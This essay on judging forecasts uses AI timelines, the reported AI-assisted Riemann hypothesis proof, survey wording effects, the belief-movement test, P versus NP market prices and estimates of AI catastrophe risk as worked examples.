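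Leaving out the people who say "never" creates a different error. For example, ten forecasters might be asked at the end of 2026 when an event will happen. Six think it has the same chance each year until it happens, with a median of 2035, and the other four think it will never happen. The average date among those who gave one is 2035. But the average probability across all ten that the event happens by the end of 2035 is only 30% (six answers of 50% and four of zero), and it doesn't reach 50% until 2050. If five of the ten said "never", it would not reach 50% at all.

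The median of the ten answers is still 2035, and it would be the same if the four skeptics had said 2036 instead of "never". Unlike an average, a median date remains usable when a minority answer "never", but it doesn't show how many people doubt that the event will happen at all. The mean can also suggest an earlier arrival than the median. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12%, because a minority gave high figures. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is the better method. The advice to publish two points of the distribution, such as the years with a 20% and an 80% chance, is better supported, because readers can't mistake two dates for a prediction of one.

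LEAP avoids the problem by asking separately whether and when AGI will arrive. Its experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which they gave a median probability of 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the other two quartiles for the date as 2039 and 2065. Multiplying 25%, 50% and 75% by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. The condition is easy to omit, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) does so in its opening summary, which gives the panel's median as 2050 without mentioning the 80%.

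### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with one of the company's unreleased Claude models. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before the announcement, Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was 2035. In July, the estimate was in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

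The probability the crowd gave to a proof in November is a better measure of its error than the nine years between its median date and the proof. A forecaster with a median of 2035, who gives a proof the same chance each year until one is found, puts 7.4% on the next twelve months and 0.6% on the next month. On that assumption, the crowd gave a proof in November roughly a 1 in 160 chance.

Even that figure depends on the choice of window, because any event looks improbable if the window is short enough. A better test is to check how much probability an older forecast gave to a proof by November 20, 2026. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) listed the Riemann question among similar ones, with a median of April 2044 and quartiles of June 2030 and February 2075. The median alone suggests a 3.6% chance of a proof each year. The lower quartile, which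 is more informative about the near future, implies 5.6% a year until 2030. At that rate, the July 2025 crowd gave about an 8% chance of a proof by November 20, 2026. If a crowd is calibrated, an outcome should come that early on about one question in twelve or thirteen.

This estimate may be too high, since forecasters who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of their 25% near 2030 than near 2025. The July 2026 forecast also looks worse than the one from a year earlier. If we assume an equal chance each year, its median in the 2040s implies only a 1% to 2% chance of a proof by November 20.

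Mowshowitz suspects that without stale forecasts the November estimate would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that half of the crowd's weight was on stale forecasts with a median 18 years away, and that the combined figure was a simple average of probabilities. For the combined median to be nine years away, the active forecasters must have had a median of about five years, or 2031, and given the next month a 1.1% chance instead of 0.6%. If two thirds of the weight was on stale forecasts, the active forecasters had a median of two and a half years and gave the next month a 2.3% chance.

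Forecasts last updated in the summer also predated the most relevant news. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved open problems in mathematics, one of them on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Fresh estimates were wrong too, so staleness doesn't explain the whole error. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050, and a fresh estimate from Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Most people who were following the news and thinking about the question that autumn did not expect a proof soon. People who knew the subject well therefore probably shared a real error.

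Its size is much harder to judge. One view is that the crowd's 0.6% a month was right, and another is that the true chance was 5% a month. A proof in November is about eight times as likely on the second view. A reader who gave the second view a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 66%. That is a large shift for one event, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the crowd was right and something unlikely happened. The proof also barely helps distinguish 5% a month from 10%.

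People also picked this question out because its result was so surprising. Metaculus had similar questions on other famous conjectures, with medians of July 2055 for the Collatz conjecture and August 2042 for the twin prime conjecture. The AI results of autumn 2026 were too numerous for selection alone to explain, but they had much the same cause.

Other forecasts of the same event differed widely well before the proof. In November 2025, a second Metaculus question, which asked about each of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, had a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. That was more than 15 years later than the July median, and it came from 21 forecasters instead of 65. In February 2026, a play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, implied about a 25% chance of a proof by its deadline, even though it also required publication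 in a prestigious journal. The Metaculus crowd had not expected the chance to reach 25% until mid-2030. The market's price deserves little weight because there was very little trading. Still, "what forecasters expected" could have meant a 25% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2044 or a 50% chance by 2059, depending on the source.

### How wording changes researchers' answers

Some of the largest gaps between forecast dates come from how the question was asked. The best evidence is from the October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their forecasts are now out of date, but they still show how much wording can matter.

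The survey split the researchers at random. Half received fixed years and gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible by each. The other half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone reached each one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published, the median answer was 20 years when researchers were asked how long until the chance is 50%, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

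The same thing happened with single occupations. In the group given fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the other group, only about 15% of researchers said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or later.

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts also got later dates when it asked about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities. It does not know which method is more accurate and gives both equal weight. Any method that produces earlier dates looks better after a few years of fast progress, so although recent progress seems to favor the fixed-probability group, that may not mean its method is more accurate.

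The second gap is even larger. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two groups' dates should be close.

| AI Impacts survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
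| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that, before the question about all occupations, the survey asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have pushed their dates back. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) adds that people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers.

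That last misreading is easy to make. The survey told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions, but Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe the occupations date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists writing about the survey can read it that way, some respondents probably did too.

Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the task date.

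Wording matters for mathematics as well. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for AI solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was 27 years away, or about 2050. In the December 2024 survey that Todd cites, it was about 2054. Respondents in 2023 were estimating when this would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to, so their date for an actual solution should have been later still. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Together with their 10% by 2027, that puts their median near 2037. But LEAP also counted a solution in which AI "substantially" assisted, its experts answered more recently, and they were different people. Any of these differences could account for much of the 17-year gap with the December 2024 survey.

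### Where the AGI dates stand

As of late 2026, published forecasts for the arrival of AGI or something like it range from 2027 to 2050, and much of that range is due to differing definitions.

Metaculus has two well-known questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and a stricter one on the first "general" AI system. To count as weakly general, a single program must pass the conversation test and, according to The Decoder, also solve the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) from pictures, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain how it does these things. The stricter question adds robotic abilities and high scores on MMLU and on APPS, a set of programming problems, according to Longterm Wiki.

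LEAP's panel members forecast something closer to an economic event. The AI must be for sale and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as human labor, and more than half of the panel must agree that these conditions have been met.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which an AI company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that they all now expect this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The most bullish of them had previously put the 50% point before 2029.

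The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee asks how anyone will grade that prediction. The report grades its own predictions every year, and by its count two of last year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Median or expected date | Main hurdle besides ability |
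|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | September 2027 | Someone has to run the tests on one system |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | November 2030 | The same, plus robotics |
| LEAP experts, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Cost limit and the panel's agreement |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
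| *State of AI Report*, AGI | October 2026 | 2027 | None stated |

The two Metaculus readings and LEAP's predate the autumn's results in mathematics, so the first four rows do not reflect the same news. Readings also go out of date quickly. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, had moved to June 2033 by October 2025, and was back in 2030 by July 2026.

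Definitions don't explain every disagreement between forecasts. In October 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a median of 2060 for "advanced AI". Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the criteria were stricter than those of Metaculus's weak question and looser than those of its strong one. Metaculus's medians at the time were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. If only the definitions had differed, the superforecasters' median would have been between those two dates, so at least 20 years of the gap came from disagreement between the two groups of forecasters.

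Those superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or changes the world as much as such AI would. That is a higher bar than "advanced AI", but their answers differed even within the survey. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

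### Four checks on a published date

A reader should check the full distribution, the definition, the age of the forecasts and the wording before using a date. A good question to practice on is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about the Millennium Prize Problems. In June 2026, its median forecast was December 2035.

The distribution puts more probability on the near future than a reader would infer from the median alone. The crowd gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, or about 8.4% a year. The rate falls to about 6.3% a year between 2030 and the median. The crowd gave 7.3% to dates after January 2070, which includes "never".

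The question counts a proof only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the result. The Riemann proof may never count, because Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way and the explanation is more than 250,000 pages long. AI will therefore probably be able to solve such problems before the date this question gives.

The forecasts may be old. The question opened in October 2024 and had only 17 forecasters in June 2026, three fewer than in November 2025. Between those two counts, the median moved from June to December 2035, perhaps only because forecasters withdrew. Where a platform shows when people last updated their forecasts, those last updated before the latest major result deserve less weight.

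The question offers a range that starts on January 1, 2030, so forecasters who expected a solution in 2026 had to give the same answer as those who expected one in 2029. The range may also have suggested to others that anything earlier was far-fetched. One can test for this by asking for the probability of a solution by the end of 2027 instead of a date. If a forecaster's date implies 11% and the direct answer is 2%, one should average the two, as AI Impacts does with its two groups, unless there is a good reason to trust one more.

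## Judge whether forecasters moved too far or too little after news

Forecasts can change sharply after AI news. In the week after the Riemann proof, a Kalshi contract on P versus NP, another famous mathematics problem, reportedly rose from 5 cents to more than 50. Anyone who needs a probability then has to decide whether traders overreacted or the old price was too low.

### A sound forecast has no predictable drift

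Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and expects to move to either 10% or 30% after next month's news. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the average is 20% and her forecast is consistent. If she is 90% sure she will move to 30%, the average is 28%, and she should say 28% now instead of waiting for the news.

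A forecast can follow this rule and still move in the same direction most of the time. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each month of releasing a model, and the deadline is six months away. The chance of a release by the deadline is 47%. After a month without one, it is 41%. So in the first month, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling six points and a 10% chance of jumping 53 points to 100%. The average change is zero, even though the forecast usually falls.

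The rule also limits how often a forecast can jump. A sound forecast that starts at p reaches a higher figure q at most p/q of the time, so forecasts that start at 5% should reach 50% at most one time in ten. Half of the events whose forecasts reach 50% should happen. If more than one in ten forecasts reached it, more than 5% of all the events would happen, and 5% would have been too low from the start.

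### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test. They measure a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over many questions, the average movement should equal the average fall in uncertainty. More movement suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction.

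For a single change from p to a new forecast p′, a little algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

If forecasts don't drift predictably, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or a forecast below 50% rises, so a positive average means that forecasters had moved too far toward certainty and later moved back. The test cannot detect errors in changes that start from exactly 50%.

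Suppose ten contracts start at 5%, and news sends one of them to 50% and the other nine to zero. The movement is 0.2025 for the contract that rose and 0.0025 for each of the others, or 0.225 in total. The total uncertainty falls from 0.475 to 0.25, which is also 0.225, so these prices pass the test. Suppose instead that a rumor raises a forecast from 20% to 40%, and a month later the forecast is back at 20%. The round trip adds 0.08 to the movement and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Two such trips add 0.16, which is the total movement a forecast starting at 20% should have, on average, by the time it settles.

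The test is useful for AI forecasts mainly because it doesn't need outcomes. It applies to any period, so one can use this year's changes to test forecasts about 2040. But passing is weak evidence of accuracy. A crowd that ignores all news and leaves every forecast at 30% passes, because both its movement and its fall in uncertainty are zero.

The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 10% should move by 0.09 on average before it settles, so reaching 3 takes about 33 such questions, and more if they share causes, as AI questions often do. A single forecast can fail the test only by swinging wildly. If it starts at 50%, a total above 2.69 is suspicious at the usual 5% level, which takes about seventeen swings between 30% and 70%. It can't fail for moving too little, because some sound forecasts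 approach certainty in tiny steps. For example, the chance that a company gets through the year without an accident rises a little with each uneventful day.

Small random fluctuations in a price can look like overreaction. Suppose a price differs from the right value by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of two points. These errors add 0.0008 to the movement per day and 0.29 over a year, which is more than any sound forecast should move on average before the question resolves. Weekly or monthly readings greatly reduce this problem, and they can be used because the rule holds for any interval between readings.

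Augenblick and Rabin tested several kinds of forecasts, including 593,218 that 3,408 people made about 291 events in a study of geopolitical forecasting from 2011 to 2014. The forecasts in that study moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Some people consistently showed more excess movement than others. Among those who forecast more often than average, a person's excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half. The organizers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some may have changed their forecasts carelessly.

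Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only 4.6% too much during sports matches, and 1.2% too much once the researchers removed very small trades. The 20% excess found among individuals may therefore not carry over to crowd forecasts, because averaging or trading may cancel much of it. The win probabilities on a baseball website moved about 7% too little even though they were well calibrated, which shows that the movement test and calibration measure different things.

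None of these results comes from AI questions, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the test on them.

### Weak news and strong news

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely possibilities was true, using clues of known reliability. A clue that is right 55% of the time should move a person from 50% to 55%. Participants overreacted to clues that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right more than two thirds of the time. The estimated switch from overreaction to underreaction was at 64%.

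The researchers fitted a formula to the answers, with strength measured as the log-odds of the clue's reliability:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

By this formula, people treat a 52% clue as a 53% clue and a 99% clue as a 94% clue. The second error is much more serious, because a 99% clue should multiply the odds by 99 but people multiply them by only about 17. If the formula also holds for people who start at 5%, they would move to 47% when they should move to 84%.

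Participants knew how reliable each clue was, which is rarely true of news. Augenblick and colleagues therefore also studied sports betting and options on the S&P 500 stock index. They used time to settlement as a stand-in for the strength of news, since today's news usually reveals little about the index's level in three months but a lot about its level tomorrow. In both markets, prices moved too much when settlement was far away and too little when it was close. For options, the switch from too much to too little came about two weeks before expiry.

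On an AI question that settles years from now, a reader should therefore suspect that forecasters moved too far after routine news, such as a slightly better test score or a rumor about a model. After a decisive result, they are more likely to have moved too little. The evidence gives no clear prediction for how the P versus NP contract responded to the Riemann proof. The experiment suggests that forecasters underreact to news this strong, but the market data suggest that they overreact when a contract has more than a year left.

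### The P versus NP contract

P versus NP, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A fast method for solving such problems could break the encryption that banks use. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported that the price for a solution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

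A sound forecast that starts at 5% can reach 50% up to one time in ten, so the jump alone doesn't show that anyone overreacted. McKenzie also picked this contract because it had jumped. All the AI contracts that cost about 5 cents in mid-November would be better evidence. If about nine lost their value for every one that reached 50 cents, the old prices were sound as a group.

Another check is to compare prices for different deadlines. On November 25, with 37 days left in the year, traders put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 16%, which is about 13% a month. Assuming the price for a solution before 2028 was exactly 50%, the two prices imply a 40% chance of a solution in 2027 if there is none by New Year, or about 4% a month. At that rate, the before-2027 contract would be worth only about 5 cents rather than 16.

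The true chance could have been higher in December if a company already had a proof and was checking it. But by Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude finished their Riemann work only four days before he announced it, so a company may not keep a finished proof secret for long. Mowshowitz thinks 16% is too high, and the comparison supports him. The usual lean toward Yes may also have raised the price.

He also thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. If the 40% chance for 2027 applied to every later year, the price would be about 70% for a solution before 2029 and 82% for one before 2030. But lower prices can be consistent with the 2028 price. If traders think AI will either solve the problem soon or fail for decades, each year without a solution makes decades of failure more likely. Traders may also pay less for a likely event because their money earns no interest until settlement,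 which can lower the price by up to about 27% over eight years at 4% interest.

Forecasts for a set of deadlines can look odd even without dramatic news. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows Kalshi prices that appear to date from before the Riemann proof. These contracts pay out only when the Clay Mathematics Institute announces an award, which can be long after someone solves the problem.

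| Deadline | Price | Implied chance in the added period, if there is no earlier award |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | – |
| Before 2028 | 13% | 10% in 2027 |
| Before 2029 | 33% | 23% in 2028 |
| Before 2030 | 38% | 7% in 2029 |
| Before 2035 | 58% | 7% a year from 2030 to 2034 |

These prices imply that 2028 is about three times as likely as 2029. Traders may have had a particular solution in mind and expected the institute to take until 2028 to accept it, or the market may have had too little trading to keep the prices consistent. The mismatch between the P versus NP deadlines is therefore only weak evidence of panic.

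To estimate how far the Riemann proof should have moved the 2028 price, suppose there are two views of AI. On the optimistic view, AI will soon solve almost any famous problem, and the chance of a P versus NP solution before 2028 is 70%. On the skeptical view, the chance is 2%. A price of 5% then implies a weight of about 4% on the optimistic view. If the Riemann proof was eight times as likely on the optimistic view as on the skeptical one, that weight rises to 27% and the price should rise to 20%. If the price had started at 15%, the same evidence would raise it to 46%. So 50% could be roughly right even if the proof did not justify a jump from 5%, because the starting price may have been too low.

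There is a good case that the 5% price was too low. OpenAI's models and then Anthropic's refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, according to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026). That hypothesis is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P and NP differ. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, responded that computer scientists should give "a little more weight" to the possibility that P equals NP. Yet the price was reportedly still 5% about three weeks later. Mowshowitz hadn't known the contract existed, so perhaps few people were watching it. Part of November's jump may have been a late reaction to October's news.

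The case for overreaction is that the Riemann proof attracted excited buyers who knew little about P versus NP. Raw Story describes social media users who feared that P equals NP and that AI was about to prove it, though most researchers still believe that P does not equal NP. The contract seems to pay out on a proof either way, so neither the fear nor the researchers' belief is much evidence of when a proof will come. Someone who buys Yes because "P = NP would be a disaster" is confusing how much the answer matters with how soon it will arrive.

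Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but has no strong opinion on the new 2028 price. He can consistently hold both views, because a price can jump further than the news justifies and still end up closer to the truth. The evidence of overreaction is clearest for the contract on a solution before 2027, which was probably overpriced. Readers have no good reason to move their 2028 forecast back to 5%.

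### Forecasts before and after o3

The AI Digest survey for 2025 ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, in December. The announcement raised the best reported score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that this was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

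The median for all respondents was 40%. A combined median always lies between the medians of the two groups, and the earlier group's was below 24%, so the later group's must have been at least 40%. The actual result was 40.7%, so later respondents were right to expect much more than the earlier group did, and they underreacted only slightly, if at all. They may have overreacted, since their median could have been well above 40%.

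The two groups contained different people, so the gap between them does not measure how much anyone changed their mind. The announcement may have attracted people who were already optimistic about AI. The survey also began showing o3's score as the starting point, which would have raised forecasts even if the later group expected the same further gain as the earlier one.

Later respondents were generally more optimistic about the other measures too. Such a general shift can make forecasts more accurate on one question and less accurate on another. The overall median for SWE-bench Verified turned out too high, so people who raised their forecasts for it after o3 may well have made them worse.

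Forecasters can also seem slow to react because they never received the news. The survey listed 35% as the best score on Cybench, the set of hacking contests, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given 72%, halving the error against the final score of 82%.

### The same panel nine months later

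LEAP gives a cleaner comparison because the same people answered twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to estimate how important AI will be by 2040. On this scale, credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The table gives the average expected level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

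| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. If the superforecasters could have predicted that they would move toward the experts, they should have already done so in 2025. But one change can't show that the shift was predictable, and the experts might equally have moved toward the superforecasters.

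The average changes were small, but some participants changed their forecasts a lot. About 15% raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of those who lowered their forecasts in a year of fast progress probably had good reasons, but people also answer vague questions about 2040 differently from one day to the next. Individual panelists may therefore have moved too much even if the group as a whole moved too little.

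We can't tell from these averages whether the group moved the right amount. Augenblick and Rabin proved that no sequence of expected values, taken alone, can show that a forecaster is unsound, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale for judging whether changes are large. In spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. If LEAP keeps asking for these probabilities, along with many others, the movement test will become possible.

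Another result from the same survey suggests the panel was still underestimating AI progress. Before the survey closed, AI had nearly reached the panel's end-of-year forecast for the length of software tasks it could complete. But this is a single result on a narrow measure, and it is weak evidence about whether AI will matter as much as agriculture.

### When AGI dates keep moving

Forecast dates for AGI moved much earlier between 2022 and 2025, which may mean forecasters were slow to react. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many people will predictably become more worried about AI once they see more capable systems. If they already expect to see such systems, they should be more worried now. The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, but is 80% sure that next year's models will lead her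 to raise this to 40%. Even if her forecast would otherwise fall to zero, her expected forecast for next year is 32%, so her forecast today should be at least that high.

The argument works when a person can say what she expects to see and how she would react. It is much harder to apply to a crowd after the fact, because if AI surprised everyone several times in a row, the forecast dates would move earlier each time, just as they would if forecasters had been slow to update.

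The record also looks less one-sided when dates are converted to probabilities, as the movement test requires. The table shows this conversion for Metaculus's stricter question, on the first "general" AI system. The conversion assumes that the chance of arrival is the same each year and treats the 2022 median as mid-2040.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Implied chance of arrival by April 2030 |
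|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | 25% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 50% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 33% |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 45% |

The median moved ten years earlier between 2022 and 2025, but the probability only doubled. A sound forecast that starts at 25% can reach 50% up to half the time, so this change is not strong evidence of underreaction. Since then, the forecast has moved in both directions. From 2022 to 2026, total movement was about 0.10, while uncertainty rose by about 0.06 instead of falling. This suggests overreaction, but total movement is far below the 3 required for the test.

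The 25% figure is based on an equal chance of arrival each year. If the 2022 crowd instead put most of its probability on the late 2030s, the starting figure might be 10%. Starting there, a sound forecast would reach 50% at most one time in five, so the evidence of underreaction would be stronger. The archived 2022 distribution would show which figure is closer.

A test for slow reactions should also exclude stale forecasts, because they can make a crowd's median drift for months after some news even if every forecaster reacts correctly on returning to the question. One way to do this is to look only at people who updated soon after the news and check whether they later moved further in the same direction. If they usually did, across many unrelated pieces of news, a reader could move a fresh forecast further than the crowd had. If they moved back just as often, the earlier run of changes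 is no reason to expect another change in the same direction.

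## Judge a small probability of catastrophe

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of ten or more, and readers have to judge them almost entirely without outcomes. Comparing forecasts with many later events usually reveals when forecasters have overreacted to AI news, but nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way.

### Why outcomes barely test these forecasts

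Suppose Dora thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and Emil thinks it is 0.1%. Dora's estimate implies a 90.4% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of ten years without a catastrophe, and Emil's implies 99.0%, so ten such years would favor Emil by a factor of only 1.09. A reader who began undecided between them should then lean toward Emil by 52 to 48. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favor him by ten to one. A single catastrophe would favor Dora by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

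The Brier score differs little between Dora and Emil. In each year without a catastrophe, Dora scores 0.0001 and Emil 0.000001, a difference of about 0.0001. Forecasting 50.01% instead of 50% for an event that happens improves a forecaster's score by about as much.

Seismologists have the same problem. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares scores for forecasts of events with a chance below 1%. The logarithmic score ranks a forecast that is four times too high above one that is a thousand times too low, while the Brier score reverses that order. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 4% instead worsens the Brier score by 0.0009 on average, and forecasting 0.001% worsens it by only 0.0001, although the second forecast would be far more dangerous to someone designing a dam. But even the logarithmic score can't make up for missing outcomes. After ten quiet years,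 it puts Emil ahead of Dora by 0.09 points in total.

Poor resolution is also hard to see when events are rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 possible disasters happen. One forecaster gives every disaster a 1% chance. Another gives 100 of them an 8% chance each and the rest about 0.2%. Eight of the 100 happen, and so do two of the rest. The second forecaster has narrowed most of the disasters down to a tenth of the list, which would be very valuable to anyone preparing for them. Yet the second forecaster's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0094 compared with 0.0099.

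AI catastrophe is only one item on the list, so nobody can measure resolution for it. There is some reason to suspect it is poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants in the 2022 XPT who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. The world may be fragile in ways that make all these risks larger, or some people may simply give higher numbers. In either case, part of a person's estimate of AI risk comes from their general outlook rather than from what they know about AI.

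Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not help much in judging a small probability of catastrophe. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) defends superforecasting against critics who care most about extreme events, but concedes that it is unclear how much the method improves probability estimates for rare, high-impact events. In the XPT, forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear link to their views on risk.

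### The tournament's estimates

The XPT's forecasts date from a month before ChatGPT came out. They are now out of date, but people still quote them. Hadshar gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
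|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high as the superforecasters', though the gap is only 0.02 percentage points.

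Four months of argument did not change either side's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. People most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events could soon have proved them wrong.

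Some participants offered more mundane explanations in the discussion under the institute's announcement. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. They also said their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that a comment thread could change anyone's mind on such a complex subject.

A later project gave people better conditions, but their views still hardly converged. The economist Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The project brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some skeptical. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgment, came to understand each other's arguments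 well.

The two groups agreed more closely about AI's capabilities and long-term risk. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. So a person who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.1% may still think AI is very dangerous over a longer period.

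### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimates were 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

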